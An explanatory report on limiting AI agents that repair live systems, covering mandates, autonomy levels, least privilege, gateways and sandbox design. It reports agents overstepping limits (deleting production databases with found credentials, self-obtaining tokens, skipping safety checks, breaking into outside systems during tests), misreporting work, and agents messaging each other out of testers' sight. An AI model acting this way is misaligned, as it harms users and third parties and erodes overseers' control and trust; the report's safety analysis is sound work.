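# Limits on AI agents that repair live computer systems: scope, repair attempts, handover, audit and expiring permission

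## What does an operations agent do, and what is a mandate?

An operations agent is an AI system that uses tools to watch, diagnose and sometimes change a running computer service. Engineers have done this job for decades. Companies that run large online services keep them on call day and night to read the measurements, work out what went wrong and act when something breaks. Google, where this discipline developed under the name site reliability engineering (SRE), now gives part of the work to software built on large language models. Microsoft sells a product that does similar work for its cloud customers. Google argues that manual operations cannot keep up with the growing volume of software. In *AI in SRE*, a white paper about the company's own practice, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues project a fourfold rise in the speed of software development as AI writes more of the code.

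Some of these agents work on production systems, which real users depend on. Engineers usually also keep a staging copy, where they try out changes first. A mistaken restart there wastes a few minutes, but in production it interrupts service to customers, and an agent can repeat the mistake before anyone notices. Anyone who deploys such an agent therefore has to decide how much authority to give it, and in what terms.

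### One alert from start to finish

Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent includes a worked example, written to illustrate the agent's intended behaviour. The example is not evidence of how often the agent succeeds.

At 3:47 a.m., monitoring software sends an alert about high memory use on a web service named prod-api. The software records the service's metrics, which are numbers such as memory in use, requests per second or the share of requests that fail, and sends an alert when one crosses a threshold. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's SRE handbook, defines an alert as a notification for a human to read, but here the agent reads it first.

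The agent acknowledges the alert and gathers evidence. Memory use is at 94% and has been climbing for two hours. The deployment history lists no recent release, so a faulty new version is an unlikely cause. The agent's record of past incidents includes a similar case from January that ended after a restart. The agent proposes a restart and posts its evidence, and an engineer presses "Approve". The agent restarts the service, checks memory use again, finds it at 42% and marks the incident as resolved.

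An agent can also use a runbook, a set of written instructions for debugging and mitigating a known kind of problem. Google uses the term "playbook" as well. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser that accompanies the white paper, describes agents at Google that follow playbooks during incidents and others that rewrite them afterwards.

In *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues tell Google's engineers to alert on what users experience, since an internal reading such as high memory use harms nobody by itself. They reserve alerts on internal readings for cases such as a hard limit that the service is about to hit. To define what users should experience, operators set a service-level objective, a target for some measured quality of the service. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example that 99% of requests of a certain type finish in under 100 milliseconds.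 The remaining 1% is the error budget, the share of requests that the operator allows to miss the target. Applied to uptime, an objective of 99.9% allows just under nine hours of downtime a year, or about 86 seconds a day. Downtime caused by a repair also counts against the error budget, and a sample message from Microsoft's agent warns that a restart may take a service down for 30 to 60 seconds.

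### Mitigation and repair

The restart lowered memory use, but it probably didn't fix the underlying problem. Stopping a program and starting it again lowers its memory use whatever caused the growth. The January incident also suggests that the problem remains, because a similar one came back after a restart.

Operators distinguish mitigation, which reduces the harm to users, from repair, which removes the root cause, the defect that would otherwise produce the same failure again. Remediation covers both, since it means any action meant to end a fault or its effects. Operators usually choose to mitigate first. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, argues that the most damaging part of an outage is the time when users can see it, and that a team should keep a few remedies ready that work without a full understanding of the problem. Her most common example is the rollback, which returns a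 service to an earlier version known to work. Another is the drain, which sends traffic away from a failing location.

These remedies still need some diagnosis. Mace's own counterexample is an engineer who drains one instance because a new release is causing errors there, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the release reaches the next instance. If dozens of other changes went in after the faulty one, a rollback also removes their bug fixes and security patches, a problem that Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect to get worse.

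If a restart always fixed the problem behind an alert, a short script could handle it. Malesevic and Heiser say that Google sees no need to replace conventional automation that already works. Microsoft argues for an agent over a script because the same symptom may require a restart one night and more capacity the next, and the agent can tell the cases apart. Customers pay for that freedom to choose, which is also why the agent needs limits that a fixed script does not.

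### Reading, writing and the autonomy levels

In the memory example, most of the agent's steps only read data, such as metrics, release records and old incidents. The restart was a write, meaning it changed the state of the system. Microsoft's agent runs read commands immediately, but in Review mode it waits for a person's approval before running a write command on Azure, the company's cloud platform. Approval is required only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so even in Review mode the agent can send an email or post to a chat channel without it.

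Letting an agent read a system's data is safer than letting it change the system, but reading can still do harm. Microsoft blocks every command that touches its store of passwords and keys, because displaying a credential is enough to leak it.

Many users let an operations agent read a live system but not change it. An engineer writing on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog reports that customers typically begin with an agent that investigates and recommends, and leave the changes to their own staff. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) found 13 evaluated operational systems, of which eight only read. The other five could propose changes or carry out limited ones, and none of those evaluations covered the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. The sample is small, and the survey notes that companies describe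 some of their agents only in engineering reports or not at all.

Google grades its agents on five levels of autonomy. Software watches the metrics at every level, and the levels differ in who does the rest of the work.

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Acts | Directs a fix of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | person | person | person | person |
| L1, assisted | software | person | person | person |
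| L2, partial autonomy | software | person | software | person |
| L3, high autonomy | software | software | software | person |
| L4, full autonomy | software | software | software | software |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report tools in use at L1, including one that suggests a probable cause to the engineer on call. Google tested that tool against a control group and measured a 10% cut in the average time to mitigate an incident. AI Operator, Google's agent for making changes, runs at L2 for critical operations, where a person must accept each proposal, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. The paper names no system at L4. It says AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents but gives no success rate, so the measured benefits come from tools that help a person investigate.

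Microsoft's two main modes, Review and Autonomous, correspond roughly to L2 and L3. Review requires approval before each infrastructure change, and Autonomous does not. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and Autonomous for staging, but its documentation lists Autonomous as the default for an incident response plan. Customers who want Review in production should check that their plan uses it.

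### The five parts of a mandate

An autonomy level records who approves and who acts. It doesn't specify how many services an L3 agent may restart, how often, or for how long. The operator must set those limits in the agent's mandate, the grant of authority that states which systems the agent may touch, which actions it may take, how many attempts it may make, how long the permission lasts and under what conditions it must stop. The permitted systems and actions together make up the agent's scope.

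Bilal and colleagues propose something similar called an "operational assurance contract", which ties each autonomy level to permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, budgets, rollback duties and an audit trail. They present it as their own synthesis, which nobody has yet tested as a whole.

A mandate can be short. One for an agent that may restart a single web service might read:

> The agent may read the metrics, logs and deployment history of prod-api. It may restart prod-api once per alert and at most twice in 24 hours. It may make no other change to prod-api or any other system. This permission ends on Friday at 08:00 unless the owner of the service renews it. The agent must stop and call the engineer on call if a new version went live in the past hour, if another incident is open on the service or its database, or if users' requests are still failing ten minutes after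 a restart.

The numbers are invented, and a real owner would take them from the service's own history and error budget.

Naming the systems limits the blast radius, which is the damage a wrong action can do. Google's white paper warns against agents that run with their developers' standing credentials, because one bad prompt could then bring down serving infrastructure worldwide. Microsoft lets a customer grant access to a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. An agent with the broad "Contributor" role on a group can manage everything in that group.

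The list of permitted actions guards against an agent using the wrong tool on the right system. A needless restart wastes a minute, whereas a needless deletion may be permanent, and Microsoft's agent refuses delete commands. Commands that grant permissions also deserve exclusion, because an agent whose account could use them might enlarge its own scope. Microsoft's examples of write commands include one of these, which assigns roles.

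Repeated restarts can do harm even when each one is within scope. A 99.9% uptime objective allows an average of 86 seconds of downtime a day, which two one-minute restarts would exceed, so the owner of such a service might cut the example's attempt cap from two to one. The argument for an end date is that the service and the model behind the agent change, so the reasons for granting a permission may no longer apply. Microsoft offers a very short-lived permission, where an agent without write access asks an administrator to authorise one operation and loses the borrowed permission when the operation ends.

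Stopping conditions deal with changes in circumstances that the other four parts cannot cover. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that draining a location may be low-risk on an ordinary day but very risky during a regional traffic peak. A list of actions or systems would not catch the difference, because both are the same in each case. A cap on attempts would not help either, since the first attempt does the damage.

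### Instructed and enforced limits

An operator can apply the mandate above by pasting it into the agent's instructions, the text that the language model reads before it starts work. Every clause is then an instructed limit, which holds as long as the model follows it. An enforced limit is set in software that the agent cannot change, such as an account that can restart nothing except prod-api. The enforced limits are those that would remain if the agent ignored all of its instructions.

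Sanchit Mehta, an engineering manager at Microsoft, argued in August 2026 that designers should assume the agent will at some point do the wrong thing. It may make a mistake, or it may read a log line that an attacker has planted to steer it. A prompt can't guarantee that the agent will follow its instructions, and Mehta says that any control the agent can inspect or influence is similarly unreliable. He also argues that if a person must approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system. Enforced limits could make more actions safe enough to run without approval. Google draws a similar conclusion and routes AI Operator's changes through a separate gateway.

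Microsoft lets administrators write rules that software checks each time the agent calls a tool. Each rule denies the call, allows it or asks for approval. In Autonomous mode, "ask" calls are approved automatically. An "allow" rule overrides an "ask" rule, and any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation. A "deny" rule overrides both, but an administrator's script can override it, and the system logs the override. The rules match tools by name, so a rule that blocks delete commands in the shell does not stop a Python script from deleting the same thing. The permissions on the agent's account would still apply to that script, which is a good reason to use both rules and permissions.

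Software can enforce some parts of a mandate more easily than others. Ordinary account permissions can limit which systems the agent can reach and what it can do to them, a counter outside the agent can block a third restart, and a credential can expire on Friday at 08:00. Stopping conditions are harder to enforce. Software can check whether a new version went live in the past hour or whether requests are failing, but it has no comparable test for a condition such as "stop if the evidence does not fit the diagnosis". AI Operator hands over to a person when it cannot identify the root cause, but this rule works only if the agent recognises that it has not found the cause.

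## How can an agent be confined to the systems its task needs?

Account permissions can keep an agent away from systems unrelated to its task, provided the agent can't obtain a more powerful credential while it works. In April 2026 an agent obtained one at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it deleted the production database.

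### PocketOS, April 2026

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of what the agent did in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. To do that it needed an API token, which a program uses in place of a password when it sends commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation on the account. The agent sent one delete command, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the production database was gone nine seconds later. PocketOS's recent backups were in the same volume.

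| Date (2026) | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the production volume. Within ten minutes PocketOS alerts Railway's chief executive on X. | PocketOS; Railway confirms the delete command |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental firms serve customers without their recent bookings. PocketOS falls back on a three-month-old backup. | PocketOS |
| Sunday 26 April | Railway recovers the missing data. | Both companies |
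| Tuesday 28 April | Railway announces that deletions through its API now wait 48 hours. | Railway |

On the Saturday, Crane believed that three months of reservations and customer sign-ups were permanently lost, and he spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* describes a partial recovery with large gaps, but later reports are more accurate. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two men were in touch. PocketOS was without the data from Friday afternoon until Sunday, so most of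 the wait came before that contact.

Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token covered the whole account and that the deletion took effect immediately. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's web dashboard, but the API had no such delay. He says that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane had concluded that the customer's backups no longer existed.

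Railway's staff already knew that the API lacked the delay. In a support thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), another customer explains that on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, they used the same API command and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. In a second thread about the case, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee says that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard and that the API documentation describes the deletion as permanent. The customer takes responsibility for the mistake and mentions no agent. An undo period would have helped in both cases.

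The agent's reason for deleting anything is harder to establish. When Crane asked, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, then listed the rules it had broken. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, so the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action. One of the rules the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, the software that stores versions of code, but deleting a volume isn't a git command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so Crane is the main witness to the agent's steps.

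Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. This distinction doesn't matter for setting limits, because the agent could read the file and the token worked.

A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion. So would running the staging agent on a machine that held no production credentials, which PocketOS could have done without any change at Railway. Crane says that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Railway disputes this, and Abdelwahab says that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, though he concedes that Railway's token-creation page did not make the choice obvious. These restrictions limit which part of the account a token reaches,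 not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the production service, a token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to the API and to backups. The delay would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have let PocketOS reverse it within minutes. Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner, and to keep backups where an action that destroys the original data cannot also destroy them.

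### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent had deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want and an agent writes the code. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, and SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent queried the database, got empty results and ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The Stack reproduces Lemkin's post announcing the loss, dated 18 July 2025.

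The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. Fortune reports that he recovered it himself, using the rollback function that the agent had said would not work. He told the magazine that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the claim. Anyone who loses data to an agent should check the recovery options in the platform's documentation or with its support staff.

The freeze was an instruction, and according to SaaStr the platform could not enforce it. The agent could damage live records because Replit gave each application a single database for both development and production, which Lemkin had not realised. A separate production database that the agent's account could not write to would have prevented the loss.

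Replit has since separated its development and production databases. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced the separation within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production when a user publishes an application. These changes can include deleting a column that still holds data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user to approve them, so a careless approval could still lose data.

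Masad also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr doubts that this is a real freeze, and the doubt seems fair if the user can switch the mode off. A stricter version would withdraw the agent's write permission until a named person restores it.

### Least privilege

Both set-ups broke the principle of least privilege, under which an account holds only the permissions its task requires. The principle is much older than AI agents, but agents make violations more dangerous. A script uses only the permissions its author had in mind, while an agent looks for ways to reach its goal. In practice, an agent's scope therefore includes every credential it can access, regardless of its mandate.

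Google applies the principle to the agent's identity as well as its permissions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require each agent to have its own identity, distinct from any engineer's, and to receive access only on demand. With separate identities, a system can reserve some actions for people and refuse them to every agent. Railway, PocketOS's host, could not tell the agent from a deployment script because the agent presented the same token that a script would have used. If it had been able to, it could have refused the deletion simply because an agent requested it.

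### Four failures at Microsoft

PocketOS and SaaStr were using general-purpose coding agents. Azure SRE Agent is a product built for operations, and it also went beyond what its designers intended. In an account of its first year in production, Microsoft describes four early failures:

- The agent's temporary token for GitHub, a site that hosts code, expired during a test. The agent read the source code of its own control software, copied the method for obtaining tokens and got a researcher to complete the login. It saved the new token for later use.
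- Asked to interpret a screenshot without any tool for reading images, the agent uploaded it to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The screenshot was a test image, but it could have held customer data.
- The agent found a customer's password or key in a code repository, quoted it in its findings and stored it in memory with a note never to use it.
- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. A logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut a machine down anyway because a similar case in its memory had been safe.

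None of these involved an attacker, and Microsoft points out that an attacker would make all of them worse. The company concluded that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, and it rebuilt the environment in four layers.

### Isolated execution and borrowed credentials

The old design put the control software, the tools, the credentials and any code the model wrote on one machine. Microsoft had taken this layout from coding assistants, where a person usually watches the screen. The layout let the agent read the control software's source code in the GitHub case and use the machine's internet connection in the screenshot case.

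Microsoft now runs each agent's tools and the model's code in a separate small virtual machine and keeps the control software elsewhere. The agent can install packages and launch programs inside its machine, but it cannot access the files that govern it. A boundary outside the machine blocks outgoing traffic unless the destination is on an approved list. Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers on one host share the core of its operating system. Blocking traffic by default also matters during testing, because some agents being tested have reached real systems by mistake.

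The tools inside the machine still have to log in to other services. Storing credentials in the machine is unsafe even with a list of approved destinations, because a thief would use a stolen GitHub token on GitHub, which the agent has to reach anyway. Microsoft's solution is to give each tool a meaningless placeholder, called a handle, instead of the credential. The tool attaches the handle to its request, and a proxy outside the machine checks the request, inserts a short-lived credential and passes it on.

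Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If the agent has approval to upload code to one branch of one repository, its handle will not open another repository or change the settings of the first. PocketOS's domain token lacked these limits, since it worked repeatedly and for every operation on the account.

The scheme protects the credentials that the platform issues, but not passwords that appear as ordinary text in logs, configuration files or command output. The agent memorised a customer's secret from such text. PocketOS's token was also in an ordinary file, so handles alone might not have protected its database. Microsoft is testing a filter internally that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it, but it can only remove those it recognises.

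### Approval by operation, target and evidence

Neither isolation nor handles would have helped with the virtual machine, because the agent had the authority to shut it down and used no stolen credential. An agent can do damage with a permitted tool when it has not finished checking the facts. Microsoft's case therefore seems to contradict Abdelwahab's claim that Railway's new connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools, makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

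Microsoft says that in production, for now, the agent can read without asking, must get a person's approval before it changes anything, and cannot delete. This rule probably describes the company's own practice, since Microsoft offers customers an Autonomous mode that departs from it.

Microsoft considers the rule safe but crude, because it treats every change alike. It is building a guard that scores each proposed action on the operation, the target and the evidence. Restarting a machine is less drastic than shutting it down, and a disposable test machine matters less than one that other production services depend on. The evidence score depends on whether the agent has current and corroborated grounds for acting, such as proof that a host has stopped responding. Low-risk actions with good evidence would go ahead, and the others would wait for a person. In the virtual machine case, the guard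 should have detected that two of the five checks were missing.

Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of the design. The company says the agent can already investigate an incident unprompted and take actions classed as low-risk, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that every change needs approval. One of its principles is to prefer fixed rules to a model's judgement, which is hard to follow when the guard has to weigh evidence.

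### Authority bounded by the caller's role

A company's engineers usually share one agent but do not all have the same permissions. If the agent has broad access and accepts requests from everyone, a junior employee can ask it to do something the employee's own account could not. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. It can also develop over time through the agent's memory, when a user with few permissions teaches the agent a habit that later affects an administrator's session.

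Microsoft sets up the agent's environment according to the caller's role, which determines which tools the agent has, which memory it can read or write, and which credentials the proxy will supply. Readers can watch the agent but not instruct it. Users can chat with it without changing how it behaves for others. Operators can manage the shared configuration, but only administrators can approve high-privilege actions or delegate the power to do so. The environment can reduce the caller's authority further, but the agent can never add to it.

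This layer alone would have done little for PocketOS, because its founder presumably had every permission. It is most useful in larger organisations, where the person chatting with the agent often doesn't know the person responsible for the database.

### The gaps Microsoft admits

Microsoft describes two gaps that it recently closed. In the first, the platform blocked an action through one tool, but the agent could still perform it through another channel that skipped the check. The shutdown of the virtual machine had also taken a path that the approval policy did not cover. The second gap involved MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting tools to language models. A connected tool server could expand what it offered after an administrator had approved it, and the protocol could not detect the change.

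Both holes arise because the limit applies to one path to a harmful effect rather than to the effect itself. An operator who wants to prevent deletions has to find every path by which the agent could delete something, including scripts, other tools and other agents. The most dependable place to block deletions is the system that holds the data, because every path ends there. Railway's delay on deletions and Replit's read-only copy both work this way.

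### Google's execution gateway

Google concentrates its checks in a gateway, called Actus or Actuation Agent, between the agent and production. AI Operator, for example, cannot run a script directly against production. Suppose it needs to drain traffic from one location, a hypothetical case that illustrates the checks Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe.

1. The gateway shows the agent a registry of permitted tools, filtered for the circumstances. Draining traffic is among them, and so is adding capacity.
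2. The agent submits its request. The gateway fills in the missing details and converts the request into a definite plan.
3. The gateway performs a dry run, which predicts the effect of the plan and its blast radius without changing anything. Google requires every system that agents use to support dry runs.
4. The gateway confirms that the plan addresses an open incident. An agent cannot drain a location on a hunch.
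5. The gateway looks for other actions already under way. Without this check, two agents might each drain a location on the assumption that the other location would absorb the traffic.
6. The gateway assesses the risk under current conditions, which include running deployments, the remaining error budget, other incidents and the time of day.
7. If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, the gateway downgrades the request from L3, where the agent acts alone, to L2, and asks an engineer to approve it. Otherwise it carries out the plan and monitors the infrastructure to see whether the action succeeded.

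The tool that performs the drain has its own safeguards, which apply to engineers and agents alike. It checks that the remaining locations have enough capacity and limits the rate of drains worldwide, so a mistake in the gateway's risk score should not be enough to take a service down.

Google's engineers also have an emergency stop called the "Red Button", which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once. Withdrawing L3 permission seems the most useful option during a large and confusing outage, because agents could keep investigating and proposing remedies while people made the decisions. Pausing an action midway could leave a system half changed, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not discuss how the gateway handles that.

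A dry run's usefulness depends on how accurately the system can predict a command's effects. To be useful for the PocketOS command, it would have had to report that the volume belonged to production and contained the backups, not just that the command was valid. The check for an open incident might have been more effective, since the agent was working on staging and had no production incident to cite.

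These controls work only if the agent has no other way to reach the systems. The PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway, so a gateway that it did not have to use would not have received the request. The stop button has the same limitation. Google's gateway is effective because Google bans standing credentials, and Microsoft's proxy works only because the agent's machine holds no real credentials.

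Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the gateway's boundaries deterministic, but they do not explain how it calculates the risk score or where the threshold is set. A low threshold would send engineers so many requests that they might start approving them unread, and a high one would let dangerous actions through.

Both companies are describing their own designs, and neither publishes comparative failure rates. Readers cannot tell how often Microsoft's agent took a harmful action before and after the rebuild, or whether Google's seven steps prevent more damage than a short list of permissions would. Microsoft's four reported failures are useful evidence that such failures occur, since a company has little reason to invent them. The claim that the new layers prevent them is based on reasoning about the design.

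### Does a narrow scope make an agent useless?

All these limits may exclude a system the agent needs, because faults spread between services. Slow responses on a website may come from a database that another team runs, and an agent confined to the website would then keep restarting the site to no effect. An operator who writes the scope in advance cannot know where the next fault will begin.

Microsoft accepts part of this. It describes restriction as only half the answer and argues that an agent needs the authority to act as well as the ability to reason. But it says operators should measure safety by where the controls are placed rather than by how many approvals they require. With firm boundaries around it, the agent can act freely inside its own machine, and the platform can grant it authority over production one task at a time, with each grant expiring when its task ends.

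An agent can be useful for investigation with a wide view of metrics and logs and very little power to change anything. Google's Investigation Dashboards, for example, gather the evidence on an incident and leave the remedy to an engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the dashboards cut the average time to mitigate the incidents they support by about 44%. The figure comes from Google, which mentions no control group, but even a much smaller effect would suggest that a tool can be useful without the power to act. However, an agent that reads more will also come across more secrets.

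Microsoft still sends every production change to a person, which is the arrangement it criticises. The guard that would relax this rule is planned but unfinished. Until someone shows that such a guard works, a narrow scope for changes looks like the better choice, and operators can widen it as they learn. For example, they can count the requests that the system refused but an engineer then carried out. If many involve the same operation on the same service, the scope is probably too narrow there.

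### When the model itself oversteps

AI developers face a similar trade-off when they train a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standards for either behavior. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

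The same model had improved at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, and that Jain finds it hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. The Azure agent showed the same kind of persistence when it obtained its own GitHub token to replace an expired login that its task needed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, also sometimes left an explicitly stated scope in simulated tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

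Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model. The episode means that a newer model may follow a mandate less faithfully than the one it replaces, so operators who rely on limits set by instructions have to test them again after each change of model. An account that can restart only prod-api keeps that restriction whichever model uses it.

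## How can tests of agents be kept away from live systems?

An operator who retests an agent each time its model changes needs a test environment that cannot harm real users. In 2026 even specialists failed to provide one. Agents under test at OpenAI, and at a contractor that tests models for several AI companies, broke into outside organisations' production systems. Agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get harmful code into a public software project.

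All of these were cybersecurity tests of how well a model could attack a computer network. The testers had told the models to break into something and had switched off the filters that block hacking in released products. Ordinary tests of operations agents do neither, so the 2026 cases are a poor guide to how often such an agent would misbehave. But the same causes can be present in a staging copy, which can also have an open network connection, a service shared with production, or a test target whose name belongs to somebody else.

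### Networks left open by mistake

The contractor, Irregular, builds simulated networks and runs unreleased models against them. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find information hidden on another machine. When Irregular tested Anthropic's models, the models were meant to stay inside the simulated network, and the prompt said they had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it until July.

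In the most serious incident, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, a model published harmful software on the open internet, and 15 outside systems ran it. In a third, a model that could not reach its target searched for alternatives online and broke into an unrelated company. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

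*Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that Irregular's engineers normally check that a fictional company name is free, but they missed the real domain because it was obscure. The model's instructions gave the target's internal addresses. The models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they went to the real domain. Giving the correct addresses was not enough to prevent this because the network allowed connections to others.

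Other developers' models also reached real systems in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models exploited a real site whose name matched a fictional target. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta has confirmed that an evaluator's misconfiguration gave its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at an undisclosed company. The Information also reports that the model altered that company's internal systems, but Meta has not confirmed this.

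Irregular traces all its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents disclosed in July involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents occurred in total.

### A shared service as the way out

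OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and installed software from an internal package store instead of the public ones. But the store could fetch files from the internet, and agents used previously unknown flaws in it to get online while looking for material that would help them solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

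The store also undermined the separation between agents. OpenAI had given many test machines the same credential for it, and agents began leaving messages there for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened, and was written for the AI evaluation organisation METR after a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. In a summary published a day later under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, each in a separate sandbox.

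The trouble began on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet exercise that required files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the store, and by 4 July agents were using the store heavily enough to make it unavailable.

That outage is relevant to testing operations agents because a test cluster may share a package store, a login system or a log collector with production. An agent that overloads a shared service can interrupt production even if it never leaves its assigned machines.

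### Internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises. AISI allowed the agents to use the internet so that they could download tools, but expected them to attack only the ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

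Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The comparison is unreliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, according to OpenAI, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the range. AISI concedes that the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

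### How long detection took

| Test | Outside activity began (2026) | Testers noticed | What alerted them | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 11 July, in Hugging Face's production systems | 19 July; connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Irregular, Anthropic's models, first three incidents | April at the earliest | 23 July | Search of old transcripts | Irregular and the affected organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
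| Irregular, Anthropic's models, fourth incident | January | August | Gathering transcripts for METR | The affected parties, then the public |
| Irregular, OpenAI's models | No date given | By 29 July | Irregular's review | OpenAI on 29 July, the affected parties, the public on 4 August |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Alert about data leaving a test system | GitHub and the users involved, OpenAI on 3 August, the public on 4 August |

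AISI took three days, even though its network was the most open. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, which came from general security monitoring rather than anything built to watch the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and told law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The two companies established the link on 20 July, when they found they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

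OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to the cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the outage of 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package store. They took the store offline and fixed the known flaws, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. The 27 June alert seems the clearest failure, because the monitoring worked but no rule required staff to stop the test in response.

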